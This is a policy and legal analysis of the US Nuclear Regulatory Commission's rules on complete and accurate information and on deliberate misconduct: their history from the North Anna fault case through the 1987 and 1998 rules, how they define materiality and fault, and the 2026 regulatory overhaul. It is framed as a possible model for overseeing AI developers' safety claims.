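# NRC Rules on Accurate Information and Deliberate Misconduct, and What They Offer AI Regulation

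## What do the two rules require, and of whom?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates nuclear power plants and other civilian uses of nuclear material. Two of its regulations deal with honesty. The accuracy rule, section 50.9 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.9), requires the companies that the NRC licenses to give it complete and accurate information and to keep complete and accurate records. The deliberate misconduct rule, 10 CFR 50.5, lets the agency act against individual employees and contractors who knowingly mislead it or knowingly cause a violation. The accuracy rule dates from 1987. The NRC adopted the first version of the misconduct rule in 1991 and gave it its present form in 1998.

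Lawmakers now face a similar problem with AI developers. Several developers publish safety frameworks describing how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models, but outsiders have few ways to check whether they follow them. Lawmakers can draw on nearly four decades of experience with penalties for similar false statements under the nuclear rules.

### Why the NRC depends on what companies tell it

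The NRC (2026) describes its job as issuing licences, conducting inspections, making and enforcing regulations, and planning for incidents. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) divides a reactor's life into design, construction, operation and decommissioning, and the NRC regulates power reactors through all four stages.

A licence is the NRC's permission to do something that federal law otherwise forbids, such as building a reactor, running one or possessing certain nuclear materials. The holder, or licensee, must continue to meet the agency's regulations to keep the licence, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Actions of Interest to Tribal Nations*. Both rules also bind applicants, meaning companies that have asked for a licence but not yet received one.

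No agency could watch all the work that a licence covers. Staff at a nuclear plant test pumps, inspect welds, calibrate instruments and walk fire patrols at all hours. NRC inspectors see a small sample of this work and read the staff's records for the rest. Similarly, the agency's engineers review the calculations and test data in a licence application but mostly don't rerun the tests. A false entry therefore hides whatever the test would have shown. It also makes the inspectors' sample less reliable, because they use the records to help decide where to look.

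### The accuracy rule, clause by clause

Paragraph (a) of the accuracy rule, the NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information*, requires two kinds of information to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The first is anything an applicant or licensee provides to the Commission, such as a licence application, an incident report or an answer to an inspector's question. The second is the records that a statute, regulation, order or licence condition requires the company to keep, whether or not anyone at the NRC ever looks at them.

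The record-keeping half of the rule applies only to records that a company is required to keep. An entry in a required logbook can break the rule as soon as a technician signs it, even if no inspector is present and the entry is never reported to the NRC. A mechanic's private notebook is not covered unless the company gives it to the NRC.

Information must be complete as well as accurate. A company that reports nine passed tests but leaves out a tenth that failed has broken the rule if the omission is material, even though everything it wrote is true. Material means capable of influencing a regulator's decision, whether or not it did. This test originated in a dispute over the North Anna plant in Virginia.

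Paragraph (a) does not include the words "knowingly" or "intentionally", so on its wording a company can break it simply by being wrong. It also places no duty on individuals. If a technician working alone makes an inaccurate entry, the company is responsible, even if every manager was honest.

Paragraph (b) requires a licensee or applicant that identifies information that matters significantly to public health and safety, or to the nation's defence and security, to notify the administrator of the NRC's regional office within two working days. For example, if a plant's engineers conclude on a Friday that a backup pump would fail in an earthquake, and no other reporting rule applies, the licensee should notify the regional office by Tuesday.

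Paragraph (b) is explicit that a company violates it only by failing to pass on information that the company has itself identified as significant. A plant that overlooks the meaning of a bad test result has not violated paragraph (b), even if that meaning would have been obvious to someone else. This protects companies from being judged in hindsight, but it also gives them an incentive to avoid reaching a conclusion, because the two-day deadline starts running only once they do. The paragraph also leaves unclear whose judgement counts as the company's when a junior engineer sees a danger and a manager disagrees.

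Paragraph (b) is also a backstop, covering only information that no other reporting rule requires the company to send.

### The deliberate misconduct rule

The misconduct rule, listed as *Deliberate misconduct* in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online version of federal regulations), covers licensees, applicants and all their employees. It also covers contractors, subcontractors, suppliers, consultants and their employees if they knowingly provide goods or services relating to the licensed activity. A foundry that fills an order from a nuclear plant is therefore covered, but one that sells bolts to a wholesaler without knowing they will end up in a reactor is not.

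The rule prohibits anyone on the list from engaging in deliberate misconduct that puts a licensee or applicant in violation of an NRC requirement, or that would have done so "if not detected". It also prohibits them from deliberately submitting information they know to be incomplete or inaccurate "in some respect material to the NRC".

The words "if not detected" mean that a person still breaks the rule if a colleague catches the problem in time. The ban on false information covers lies to the licensee, the applicant or one of their contractors as well as lies to the NRC. A welder who knowingly gives a foreman a false inspection sheet has therefore broken the rule even if the sheet never leaves the building. This matters because individuals seldom write to the regulator. They write to their supervisors, and the company relies on what they wrote when it reports to the regulator.

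For the ban on causing violations, the rule defines deliberate misconduct as an intentional act or omission that the person knows would put the company in violation of an NRC requirement. The definition also covers a person who knows only that the act or omission breaks a "requirement, procedure, instruction, contract, purchase order, or policy" of the company or its contractor.

That alternative removes a defence that would otherwise be strong, which is ignorance of NRC requirements. A guard who skips a fire patrol required by the plant's licence may never have read the federal regulations and may not know that the patrol is an NRC matter. It is enough that the guard knows the plant's own procedure requires it. The NRC must still show that the skipped patrol put the plant in violation of an NRC requirement, or would have done. An employee who knowingly breaks the company's parking policy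 commits no offence against the NRC, because nothing in the licence depends on parking.

The two rules can also apply to the same act. When an employee falsifies a required record, the company breaches the accuracy rule, and the employee is responsible under the misconduct rule for causing that breach.

### Five degrees of fault

The consequences of producing a false record depend heavily on the person's state of mind. Five useful degrees range from innocent error, which involves no fault, to actual knowledge. In between, negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the job would take. Careless disregard is reckless indifference to whether one is breaking a requirement, which is worse than negligence but short of knowledge. Deliberate ignorance means believing that something is probably false or unlawful and acting to avoid confirming it.

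Suppose a plant's licence requires it to test a backup cooling valve every month and keep the results. The valve must open within ten seconds. A technician signs a record stating that the valve opened in eight seconds, when it actually took fourteen.

| Degree of fault | How the false record came about | Accuracy rule (the company) | Deliberate misconduct rule (the technician) |
|---|---|---|---|
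| Innocent error | Her timer passed its last calibration and has since developed a fault that nobody could have noticed | Reaches it, on the wording | Does not reach it |
| Negligence | She timed the neighbouring valve because she forgot to read the tag | Reaches it | Does not reach it |
| Careless disregard | She realises that she may have timed the wrong valve, doesn't mind either way, and signs | Reaches it | Does not reach it, unless she knowingly broke a plant procedure |
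| Deliberate ignorance | She thinks she probably timed the wrong valve and stays away from the tag so as not to find out | Reaches it | Open to argument: does avoiding knowledge count as knowing? |
| Actual knowledge | She timed the right valve, read fourteen seconds and wrote eight | Reaches it | Reaches it |

The accuracy rule does not depend on anyone's state of mind, so it covers even blameless mistakes, though the NRC does not necessarily pursue companies over them. The technician's state of mind still matters in the company's case because it affects the severity level the NRC gives the violation, from I (most serious) to IV.

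The exception in the careless disregard row is broader than it looks. Suppose the plant's procedure tells technicians to copy down the tag number before they time a valve, and she knows this but skips the step. She is only reckless about whether the eight seconds is accurate, so the ban on knowingly false information doesn't apply to her. But she knowingly skipped a required step, which led to a false record and put the company in violation, so the ban on causing violations does apply. The more detail a company writes into its procedures instead of leaving to judgement, the further down the scale the misconduct rule can reach, and the more personal liability its staff face.

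### The same rules for other licences

The NRC sorts its regulations into numbered parts, mostly by type of licence or activity. Part 50 has traditionally covered power reactors, and other parts have their own versions of the two rules. Versions of the accuracy rule include 30.9 for byproduct material (chiefly radioactive material that reactors and accelerators produce), 40.9 for source material (uranium and thorium), 70.9 for special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), 54.13 for renewing a reactor licence and 72.11 for storing spent fuel. The eCFR text of 30.9 repeats the two-day duty in nearly the same words, as does FindLaw's *Completeness and accuracy of information*, the text of 52.6, which covers combined reactor licences and design approvals. The NRC's text of 72.11 also binds certificate holders, the companies whose cask designs the agency has approved.

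The newest versions of the two rules are in Part 53, which Bloomberg Government's *US Unveils New Reactor Licensing to Streamline Nuclear Buildout* (2026) calls the NRC's first new framework for approving reactors since 1989. Part 53 is open to any reactor technology. According to NEI Magazine (2026), the NRC unveiled the final version on 25 March 2026, to take effect 30 days after publication. Section 53.050 covers deliberate misconduct, and Section 53.070 covers accuracy. The wording of 53.070 in eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information* closely follows the 1987 text but adds holders of permits, design certifications and standard design approvals. A company that designs reactors but never runs one therefore owes the NRC the same accuracy as an operator.

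### Would the 2026 overhaul change either rule?

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, requires the NRC to review and revise its regulations wholesale. In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to the NRC's chairman that put the scale of the effort at 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents.

Neither the accuracy rule nor the misconduct rule is among the main changes in the two proposals that bear most directly on existing reactors. The July proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would amend eight parts, including 50 and 53. Its major provisions concern construction, safety thresholds, quality assurance, siting, emergency planning and licence renewal, among other things, and include no change to 50.5, 50.9 or their Part 53 counterparts. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation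 Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists ten main changes in the September proposal, and neither rule is among them. These lists are good evidence about policy, but they could omit small conforming edits to the text. Both rules will most likely survive in substance.

Neither proposal was due to be final before the end of 2026. A July timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed the final version of the July proposal as planned for 29 December. Comments on the September proposal closed on 9 November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

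The position is less settled outside the main reactor parts. Parts 30, 40, 70 and 72 each contain their own versions of the two rules. A June proposal on materials licensing would amend all four parts and revise reporting requirements for fuel and materials facilities, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Licensing Rewrite for Advanced Nuclear Fuel Infrastructure*. The NRC has also proposed rules for microreactors, with a new Part 57 (HPS, 2026). Developers who use Part 57 will owe the same duties only if it contains its own versions of the two rules or incorporates those of another part.

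The overhaul could matter a good deal even if the text of both rules stays the same, because it would change how much information they govern. The September proposal would cut routine reporting and record-keeping, and the July proposal would drop some record-keeping after licence renewal. The accuracy rule covers records that a company must keep, so it would no longer cover records that become optional, unless the company submits them to the NRC. The two-day duty to notify could cover more information, because it applies where no more specific reporting rule does. If the NRC repeals a specific rule, the duty would cover significant information that the company used to report under that rule, but only once the company has identified the information as significant.

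The July proposal would also reduce the NRC's own checks. Licensees could change some safety analysis methods without prior NRC review, provided they adopt an acceptable programme for validating their models. New quality assurance criteria would remove NRC oversight of some suppliers "when appropriate". A supplier who knowingly sold a plant substandard parts with false paperwork would still break the misconduct rule, but the NRC would have fewer chances to notice.

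In October 2026 the NRC finalised amendments to Parts 50 and 53 that let companies seeking commercial licences build on earlier Department of Energy or Department of War authorisations of demonstration reactors. Applicants can use test data and analyses from those programmes (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). Once submitted, such data is information provided to the Commission, so on the wording of the accuracy rule the applicant is responsible for its accuracy, even though a government programme produced it.

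## When is a statement or omission material, and can an honest mistake break the rule?

An honest mistake can break the accuracy rule. The NRC settled this in 1976, eleven years before it wrote the rule, when it penalised Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) for statements the company had believed. The rule's approach to omissions and materiality comes from the same case.

### The fault under North Anna

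VEPCO was building four reactors at North Anna in Virginia. In August 1973 a citizens' group, the North Anna Environmental Coalition, asked the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, to reopen the licensing proceedings. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975), the Coalition charged that company officials had learned of a geologic fault at the site as early as February 1970 and had not reported it. VEPCO, independent geologists and government officials investigated that year and confirmed that a fault ran through the excavations for all four reactors.

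A fault endangers a reactor if it might move again. The agency concluded in June 1974 that this one was inactive and let construction continue. By then it had opened a separate inquiry into what VEPCO had told it. A three-member licensing board, a kind of tribunal on which the agency's own staff may not sit, heard the case.

The Coalition alleged 24 false statements, which the parties agreed to cut to 19. In one, from a safety report dated 30 April 1973, VEPCO wrote that it neither knew of nor suspected any faulting in the rock at the site. The company had begun its own study of the fault about a week earlier.

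Three years earlier, in 1970, John Funkhouser, a geology professor at a local college, had told VEPCO's resident engineer that serious faulting was evident at the site. The engineer did not understand what this meant and did not tell his superiors, so VEPCO pleaded ignorance. The board held that the company knew whatever its employees had been told, because otherwise it could escape responsibility whenever an employee or contractor failed to pass something on. This holding matters for a sentence like the one in the safety report, which describes what the company knew as well as the rock.

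In September 1975 the board found 12 of the statements false and fined VEPCO $60,000, the maximum of $5,000 for each. It also ordered the company to draft a policy on its duty to report, to assess whether its management could carry out that policy, and to review its arrangements with contractors. The largest previous fine in the industry was $5,000. The Coalition had asked for $705,000. A commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter called it regrettable that the board had not suspended the construction permits, and suggested that VEPCO's $600 million investment in the site was the real reason. One board member, Lester Kornblith, dissented in part. He found only six false statements, because the agency's reporting requirements had changed during the period, but he would have fined the company $75,000 for one of them alone.

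Both sides appealed within the agency. In 1976 the Commission, the body that heads the NRC, upheld seven of the charges and set the fine at $32,500. Both sides then appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, which fully affirmed the Commission's order in *Virginia Electric & Power Company v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). The Justice Department had meanwhile recommended against criminal prosecution.

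### What the Commission decided

The Atomic Energy Act allows the agency to revoke a licence for "any material false statement" in an application. Everyone in the case accepted that VEPCO had believed its statements when it made them, so the dispute was about whether a false statement has to be a lie. The Commission ruled that it does not, and the Fourth Circuit agreed, finding this strict reading consistent with the agency's duty to protect public health and safety.

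The licensing board's practical reason was that penalties can deter ignorance by making a company work harder to collect and report accurate information. It conceded that they cannot deter a truly innocent act. At North Anna, a rule that penalized only lying would have given VEPCO no reason to improve communication between its site engineer and its head office. Such a rule might even have given other companies a reason to keep their head offices uninformed.

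Three of the charges concerned things that VEPCO had left out. The NRC later recounted in the Federal Register (1987) that the company had twice failed to present evidence of suspected faulting at hearings on its construction permits, and had not handed over reports by its own geology consultant. Although silence is not a statement in ordinary English, the Commission read "material false statement" as covering silence on "issues of major importance to licensing decisions", because the agency could not do its job without full information.

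The Commission judged materiality by asking whether a reasonable member of the agency's staff "should consider the information in question in doing his job". The NRC's 1987 notice describes the same test as whether the information has a natural tendency or capability to influence an agency decision-maker.

Because the test concerns what a reviewer should consider, a company can't defend a false figure by showing that the reviewer was careless and would have skipped the page. The licensing board had already rejected the argument that a statement is material only if an official relied on it or would have acted differently had it been correct. Nor did it help VEPCO that the fault turned out to be harmless. The agency's geologists could establish that it was inactive only by studying it, and they couldn't study it until they knew it was there.

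The test also uses an expert's point of view. The Coalition had argued instead for the standard of an ordinary reasonable citizen. That standard would probably have covered more statements and omissions, since a layperson might be alarmed by a crack that a geologist would dismiss. But companies would have had a harder time knowing what to report, because it is easier to predict what matters to a reviewer's work than what would worry a citizen.

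### Why the Commission excused a consultant's opinion

Two of the 12 charges that failed concerned a consultant's opinion. It seems inconsistent at first that a consultant's honest belief should excuse anyone when VEPCO's own honest belief did not excuse VEPCO.

A statement of opinion reports a conclusion. If a geologist writes "in my judgement this rock is sound", the statement is accurate if the geologist holds that conclusion and did competent work to reach it, even if the rock later proves unsound. A company that writes "the borings found no fractures" is instead making a claim about the borings, which is false if the drilling logs show fractures.

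The Fourth Circuit pointed to both conditions. The consultant had sincerely held the opinion, and the investigations behind it were "neither inadequately nor negligently conducted". The court added that its decision would not protect an applicant who submitted an opinion nobody genuinely held, or who disguised a false statement of fact as an opinion.

Sincerity and care therefore determine whether an opinion breaks the rule, but for a statement of fact they affect only the penalty. (The court cited VEPCO's lack of intent to deceive when it rejected the Coalition's complaint that the $32,500 penalty was too small.) The exception for opinions could apply to many statements in safety submissions, which are full of forecasts and engineering judgement. It doesn't cover guesses, because the opinion must rest on competent investigation.

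### Ten years of "material false statements"

After North Anna, the NRC applied the statutory phrase "material false statement" to errors of every kind. Zech (1986), then the agency's chairman, sent a congressman a list of all 25 enforcement actions it had taken for such statements. American Testing Laboratories lost its licence in December 1983 after its manager wilfully gave an inspector false information. Boston Edison paid $250,000 for a written false statement about its Pilgrim plant and for failing to report that the plant was out of compliance.

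Other cases were less serious. Cleveland Electric gave an incomplete answer about its use of herbicides and their possible effect on an endangered species. Omaha Public Power District gave incorrect information about lubricants on fasteners. Alexandria Hospital paid $1,500 for misstating how many cases a physician had taken part in and how many physicians could use radioactive materials. In seven of the 25 entries, the NRC issued a notice of violation but no fine. But all of these organisations had officially made a material false statement, which the public took to mean that they had lied.

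Companies disliked this, and in March 1984 the NRC asked for comments on the policy. It received 29 responses, then appointed an advisory committee of outsiders, which heard 46 witnesses. According to the Federal Register notice, the committee reported in 1985 that the label was likely to impede the flow of information to the NRC, if it had not already done so. It found growing pressure within companies to limit what staff said aloud to the agency, damage to staff morale, and an open-ended liability for omissions that companies could not control. It concluded that the policy was "too blunt and heavy an instrument" to make information more accurate.

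Much of the testimony came from companies and law firms with an interest in a more lenient policy, which is a reason to treat it with some caution, but the complaint about the label is persuasive. A company that expects the same accusation for a slip about herbicides as for a lie to an inspector has good reason to have lawyers edit every answer. The NRC itself feared that licensees would concentrate on qualifying what they said instead of getting it right.

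### What the 1987 rule changed

To solve this, the NRC proposed the accuracy rule in March 1987, and *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987) records that the commissioners approved the final version that December. Under the rule, an honest error is still a violation, and the NRC can still respond with anything up to revoking the licence. But the violation is now called "inaccurate or incomplete information".

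The NRC reserved the term "material false statement" for egregious cases. Its examples were a written or sworn statement by someone who knew it was wrong or showed careless disregard for whether it was right, and an unsworn spoken statement by someone who clearly knew it was wrong. The advisory committee would have excluded unsworn spoken statements entirely. Congressman Sam Gejdenson had worried about such a change, and Zech assured him that the proposal would cover some unsworn statements.

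A few commenters wanted to keep the old "false statement" label for a broad range of errors because they thought the fear of being called a liar makes companies report promptly and fully. The NRC replied that this fear makes people say less. It also saw little remaining legal value in the label, because the Atomic Energy Act allows it to revoke a licence for breach of any NRC regulation. Once a regulation required accuracy, the NRC no longer needed to prove a "false statement" to use its strongest sanction.

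Turning the duty into a regulation also clarified which communications it covers. Some lawyers argued that the statute's phrase covered only licence applications and sworn answers to formal requests. The NRC accepted that this reading was possible, so it also based the new rule on its general powers to license and make regulations. The rule covers everything a company tells the agency, in speech or writing, for as long as it holds the licence.

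The NRC kept its existing test of materiality. In 1984 it had asked whether to limit the test to information that was important for safety, or to statements that had actually influenced a reviewer, but it adopted neither limit. It promised to apply a "rule of reason" to completeness. Reviewers often ask for more detail, and a follow-up question does not by itself show that the original application was incomplete. One commenter predicted a "compliance nightmare" if the standard applied to internal quality assurance files, which get far less scrutiny than letters to the agency. The NRC answered that the records it requires have always had to be accurate.

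The rule did change how the NRC treats silence. Under paragraph (a), an omission is a violation if it makes a company's statement materially incomplete or inaccurate. Complete silence falls under paragraph (b), the two-day duty to notify, which applies only to information that the company has identified as significant. The NRC acknowledged that this approach was narrower than the North Anna doctrine and would reduce the burden on licensees.

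### Spoken statements and prompt corrections

Speech posed a special problem, because staff at a plant talk to inspectors every day and management can't review what they say first. The enforcement policy that the commissioners approved with the rule lists seven things that the NRC may consider before acting on a spoken error:

- how much the speaker should have known, given their position, training and experience
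- whether they had the time and opportunity to check
- any intent or negligence
- how formal the conversation was
- whether it was reasonable for the NRC to rely on the answer
- how important the information was
- how reasonable the explanation for the error is

Enforcement also depends on who made the mistake. The NRC normally takes no action over an innocent mistake in an unsworn conversation unless it concerns significant information and comes from a "licensee official". That term covers first-line supervisors and everyone above them, as well as licensed individuals, radiation safety officers and named users of radioactive material. The NRC may also act if it gave the company a transcript or meeting summary containing the error and the company did not correct it promptly.

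Correcting an error does not undo the violation, but it often spares the company a penalty. Chilk's text lists what the NRC will normally consider: how easy the error was to detect, how quickly the company corrected it, who found it, and whether the NRC had already relied on it. If the company promptly finds and corrects the mistake before the NRC has relied on the information or raised a question about it, the NRC will generally take no action. Reliance is therefore central to enforcement, even though it is irrelevant to whether the company broke the rule.

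This gives a company a strong reason to recheck a submission in the days after sending it. The incentive is weaker for an error that is found years later, after the NRC has based a decision on it, because the assurance no longer applies.

The current enforcement policy still has a section on inaccurate and incomplete information, according to the table of contents in Wright's *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*. The NRC (2026) did not list that section among the main changes when it announced its latest revision of the policy in February.

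### One submission with two different slips

Suppose a plant inspects a cooling pipe every two years and asks the NRC for permission to wait eight years until the next inspection. The plant installed the pipe ten years ago with a wall 10.4 millimetres thick, and the wall must not get thinner than 8.0 millimetres. The application gives the thinnest current reading as 9.8 millimetres. That means the wall has lost 0.6 millimetres in ten years, or 0.06 a year. At that rate it would take another 30 years to reach the minimum, so the request looks safe.

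In the first variant, the gauge actually read 8.9 and a clerk swapped the digits. Two engineers checked the letter and missed the error. The pipe has lost 1.5 millimetres, or 0.15 a year, so it will reach its minimum in six years, two years before the next inspection. A reasonable reviewer should consider the thinnest reading when deciding how long the plant can wait, so the error is material. The company has therefore broken the rule, although nobody lied. The violation might be serious, because the 1987 examples put an error at severity level II if the correct information would probably have led the NRC to a different regulatory position.

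In the second variant, the clerk copies the reading correctly but swaps two digits in the gauge's serial number. This is also an innocent copying mistake. But the reviewer can't use a serial number to judge how fast the pipe is wearing, so the error is not material and there is no violation. The answer would change if the manufacturer had recalled the gauge that the plant really used, because the correct number would have given the reviewer a reason to doubt the readings.

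In the first variant, the error is still material if the NRC rejects the request for an unrelated reason without looking at the reading. If the company phones in the right figure the next morning, before anyone at the agency has used or questioned the wrong one, it has still broken the rule but can generally expect no enforcement action. Now suppose the reading was correct, but the letter also predicted, wrongly, that wear would continue at the same rate. That prediction is an opinion, and the company is safe if its engineers believed it and had studied the pipe competently.

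### Whose honest mistakes count?

Vendors and other firms that the accuracy rule does not cover also send the NRC technical work. This includes topical reports, each on a single safety subject, which several plants can cite in their applications. The NRC has acknowledged that the 1987 rule did not address such firms. The misconduct rule does cover vendors, but only for deliberate falsehoods.

Lieberman petitioned the NRC to close this gap, and in 2019 the agency declined. According to RadWaste Monitor, Lieberman complained that vendors had "a moral but no legal incentive" to be accurate, since the NRC did not require their reports to be free of inadvertent and negligent errors. In a vote on the petition, an NRC commissioner noted that applicants and licensees remain responsible for safety even when they rely on someone else's material. The staff had concluded that a new rule would bring little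 practical benefit.

This answer is reasonable if the plant can check the vendor's work, but less convincing if the plant bought the analysis because it lacked the expertise to do its own. The penalty for a mistake then falls on a company that had little chance of spotting it.

### Does the duty to notify reward not looking?

A more serious weakness is that paragraph (b) gives companies an incentive not to work out what a bad result means. The NRC considered a broader duty to report any "information material to the regulatory process", but rejected it because companies could not have predicted what the agency would consider material. The NRC argued that companies would then have had little incentive to search their own files for reportable information.

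The NRC also had two answers to the charge that its narrower wording rewards ignorance. First, it can infer that a company recognised the danger from the meetings it held, the analyses it ran or other steps it took to evaluate the matter, even if the company never wrote down a decision that the matter was significant. Second, if a company's failure to recognise important information raises serious questions about its competence or trustworthiness, the NRC can modify, suspend or revoke its licence, even if the company has not violated paragraph (b).

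The first answer can be used against a company that investigates a problem and then keeps quiet, but not against one that avoids the meeting. It could even discourage meetings, since each one creates evidence. The second does cover wilful blindness, but the NRC has to find out about the problem some other way, and suspending a licence is a drastic response to one neglected test result.

The NRC could also have taken a middle course and required companies to report whatever a reasonable licensee would have recognised as significant, much as its materiality test is based on what a reasonable reviewer should consider. Part 21 of its regulations already required formal programmes to identify and evaluate certain safety information, but the NRC chose not to require such programmes for paragraph (b) and said that it expected "a professional attitude toward safety" instead.

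North Anna shows the drawback of this choice. In 1970 a professor warned an engineer, who did not see why the warning mattered. On those facts VEPCO would not have violated paragraph (b), because nobody at the company had recognised the warning as significant. The accuracy rule would have applied only later, under paragraph (a), once the company gave the agency untrue or incomplete information about the site. VEPCO was bound to reach that point eventually, because an applicant has to describe the geology under its reactors. The gap is wider for dangers that no required report or record would cover. The NRC thought few of these remained by 1987, because it had added many specific reporting requirements since the North Anna decision.

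The 1987 proposal would also have personally required reactor operators, the individuals the NRC licenses to run a plant's controls, to notify the agency. The commissioners deleted this requirement from the final rule, so an operator who recognised a danger but could not persuade a manager had no personal duty under the accuracy rule to tell the NRC.

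## How did the NRC come to regulate individual employees and contractors?

Under the accuracy rule of 1987, the NRC could penalise a company whose employee lied. But no regulation let the agency act against the employee unless that person held an NRC licence, as reactor operators do. The misconduct rule of 1991 extended the NRC's reach to unlicensed employees, and suppliers soon disputed whether the agency had the power to apply the rule to them.

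### The wrongdoer who finds another job

The NRC described the problem in a proposed rule of April 1990, whose full text accompanies an internal email, Evans's *Re* (2002). When the agency caught someone falsifying records at a plant, it could order the plant to take that person off licensed work, or confirm by order that the plant had already done so. But the order applied only at that plant, so the person could look for a job at another one, and often neither the NRC nor the new employer would know about the past conduct. If the NRC had issued no order, even the old employer could rehire the person. Former employers feared lawsuits and were reluctant to pass on anything damaging, so reference checks were a weak safeguard.

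Contractors and vendors created a similar problem. A laboratory that sent a plant false test data could put the plant in violation, and the NRC would then act against the plant. The NRC had placed some conditions on individuals through settlements, including one with Finlay Testing Laboratories in 1988, but a settlement needs the other side's consent. The NRC acknowledged in a companion proposal that its procedural regulations contained no process for acting directly against people without licences, although it believed that the Atomic Energy Act allowed this.

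The NRC admitted that it knew of few such cases. It expected to act against fewer than five unlicensed people a year, when it was handling more than a hundred serious enforcement actions annually. It justified the rule by arguing that even one dishonest person could do a great deal of harm.

### The 1990 proposal

The proposed rule prohibited anyone from "willfully" causing a licensee to violate an NRC requirement. The NRC counted conduct as willful if the person knew that it was prohibited or showed careless disregard for whether it was. By the NRC's description, a person who "blinds himself or herself to the realities" of whether a violation has occurred shows careless disregard. The rule did not cover negligence, which the NRC expected employers to deal with.

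The proposal also had a catch-all provision for misconduct that broke no NRC requirement, either because of how the NRC had worded the requirement or because it had not yet regulated the subject. The NRC's example was drug use on the job by employees of a company licensed to use nuclear materials. The NRC could issue an order against anyone whose willful misconduct arose from activities within its jurisdiction and made it doubt that licensed work would be safe. It could fine the person only for disobeying the order, not for the misconduct itself.

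A safety regulator would understandably want this power, but workers would have had little warning of what conduct was punishable, because that would have depended partly on how much the conduct reduced the NRC's confidence.

### What the NRC dropped in 1991

The final rule, which took effect in September 1991, was narrower than the proposed one. It covered "deliberate" rather than "willful" misconduct, which excluded careless disregard. Evans, who worked in the NRC's Atlanta office, later summed up the new test as knowing of a requirement and violating it.

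The NRC wanted to confine the rule to a few egregious cases. Callan (1997), in *Final Rule*, quotes its assurance that conscientious people need not fear personal liability for mistakes, and that actions against individuals "need to be closely controlled and judiciously applied". The NRC had said almost the same thing in 1990, but requiring knowledge gave honest employees more protection than the 1990 text did. Under that text, an employee who had made a mistake would have been safe only if investigators classed it as negligent rather than reckless, which is hard to judge after the event.

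Removing careless disregard also put some culpable people out of reach. It left unclear whether the rule covered people who blind themselves to the facts, whom the 1990 definition of careless disregard had included. The NRC proposed in 2014 to cover deliberate ignorance explicitly, but later abandoned the idea.

The final rule also dropped the catch-all. In its place was a specific ban, which the 1990 text had lacked, on deliberately giving the NRC, a licensee or a contractor information that the person giving it knows to be materially incomplete or inaccurate. This kept part of the catch-all's reach, because a person can break the ban without causing anyone to violate a requirement. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, later complained that this made the ban too broad. The NRC agreed that the ban covered such conduct but argued that someone who knowingly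 gives false safety information may be unfit for nuclear work whether or not a violation follows.

The ban is much clearer than the catch-all, since people generally know when they are lying. But it doesn't cover the NRC's own example from 1990. The misconduct rule does not apply to an employee's drug use if no requirement prohibits it and the employee doesn't lie about it.

### The consultant who got away

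The 1991 rule also had a gap, which a case exposed within months. Dr Randall Orem had obtained a licence to use radioactive material. The application described the facility "as being finished at this time", but nobody had started building it. *Changes to the Deliberate Misconduct Rule* (Taylor, 1996) describes the proposed site as a private home without adequate provision for handling the material safely. A consultant had prepared the application and supplied the false information.

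The NRC revoked Orem's licence in November 1991 but could not act against the consultant. The misconduct rule covered licensees and their contractors, and Orem was still an applicant when the consultant submitted the information. Taylor called the omission of applicants an apparent oversight. It was significant because an application is where false information can most help someone get a licence that the NRC should refuse.

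The agency then noticed a similar problem with the certificates it issues for spent fuel cask designs. A certificate holder need not be a licensee or have a contract with one, so a company that obtained a certificate with faked test data might not have put any licensee in violation.

In October 1996, the NRC proposed extending the rule. It received six comments and made no changes in response. The final version, the NRC's *Deliberate Misconduct by Unlicensed Persons* (1998), took effect in February 1998, more than six years after the Orem order. It extended the rule to applicants for licences, applicants for and holders of various certificates, permits and approvals, and the employees, contractors and consultants of all of them.

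The NRC clarified two limits of the rule in its replies to the comments. A utility worried about preliminary figures that companies send the agency before meetings. The NRC replied that submitting information is not deliberate misconduct if the sender acknowledges that it is incomplete, provides it in good faith based on the best evidence available, and corrects it later. An equipment maker asked about records of equipment malfunctions. The NRC answered that if a company is not required to keep such a record, a person who writes a false one does not break the rule until somebody submits it to the NRC or to a company the rule covers.

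The extended rule does not expressly mention people who use nuclear material without the licence they need. Callan reported that the NRC's staff thought it covered them anyway.

A wrongdoer could still move to an Agreement State, one of the states that regulate many users of nuclear material in place of the NRC. The NRC had not required these states to adopt the 1991 rule, but by 1997 its staff were recommending that the states adopt the essential parts of the rule's versions for nuclear materials.

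### The legal argument for reaching people without licences

The NRC can make only those rules that Congress has authorised. Its argument that the Atomic Energy Act authorises this one has four steps:

1. Section 161 lets the agency regulate activities. Section 161b allows it to set "standards and instructions" for possessing and using nuclear material. Section 161i allows regulations and orders "to govern any activity authorized pursuant to" the Act, to protect health and minimise danger to life and property.
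2. Congress did not specify which people are subject to these powers. The NRC concluded in 1991 that its authority over people therefore extends as far as its authority over the subject, so it covers anyone who acts within the regulated field, licensed or not.
3. Section 234 allows fines against "any person" who violates certain licensing provisions, or a rule issued under them. Those provisions mostly forbid having or using nuclear material or facilities without a licence. A technician at a licensed plant doesn't break them by lying, so the NRC needed a rule that the technician could personally break.
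4. The misconduct rule prohibits the individual's own conduct, and the NRC issued it partly under the licensing provisions listed in section 234. A person who breaks it therefore becomes liable to a fine.

The NRC supported the second step partly by analogy with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), because, as it conceded in 1990, only a few court decisions dealt with the scope of section 161, usually in passing. Congress had empowered the FCC to issue orders "necessary in the execution of its functions". The NRC cited the Supreme Court's 1968 decision in *United States v. Southwestern Cable* as establishing that the FCC could issue such orders to companies with or without a licence.

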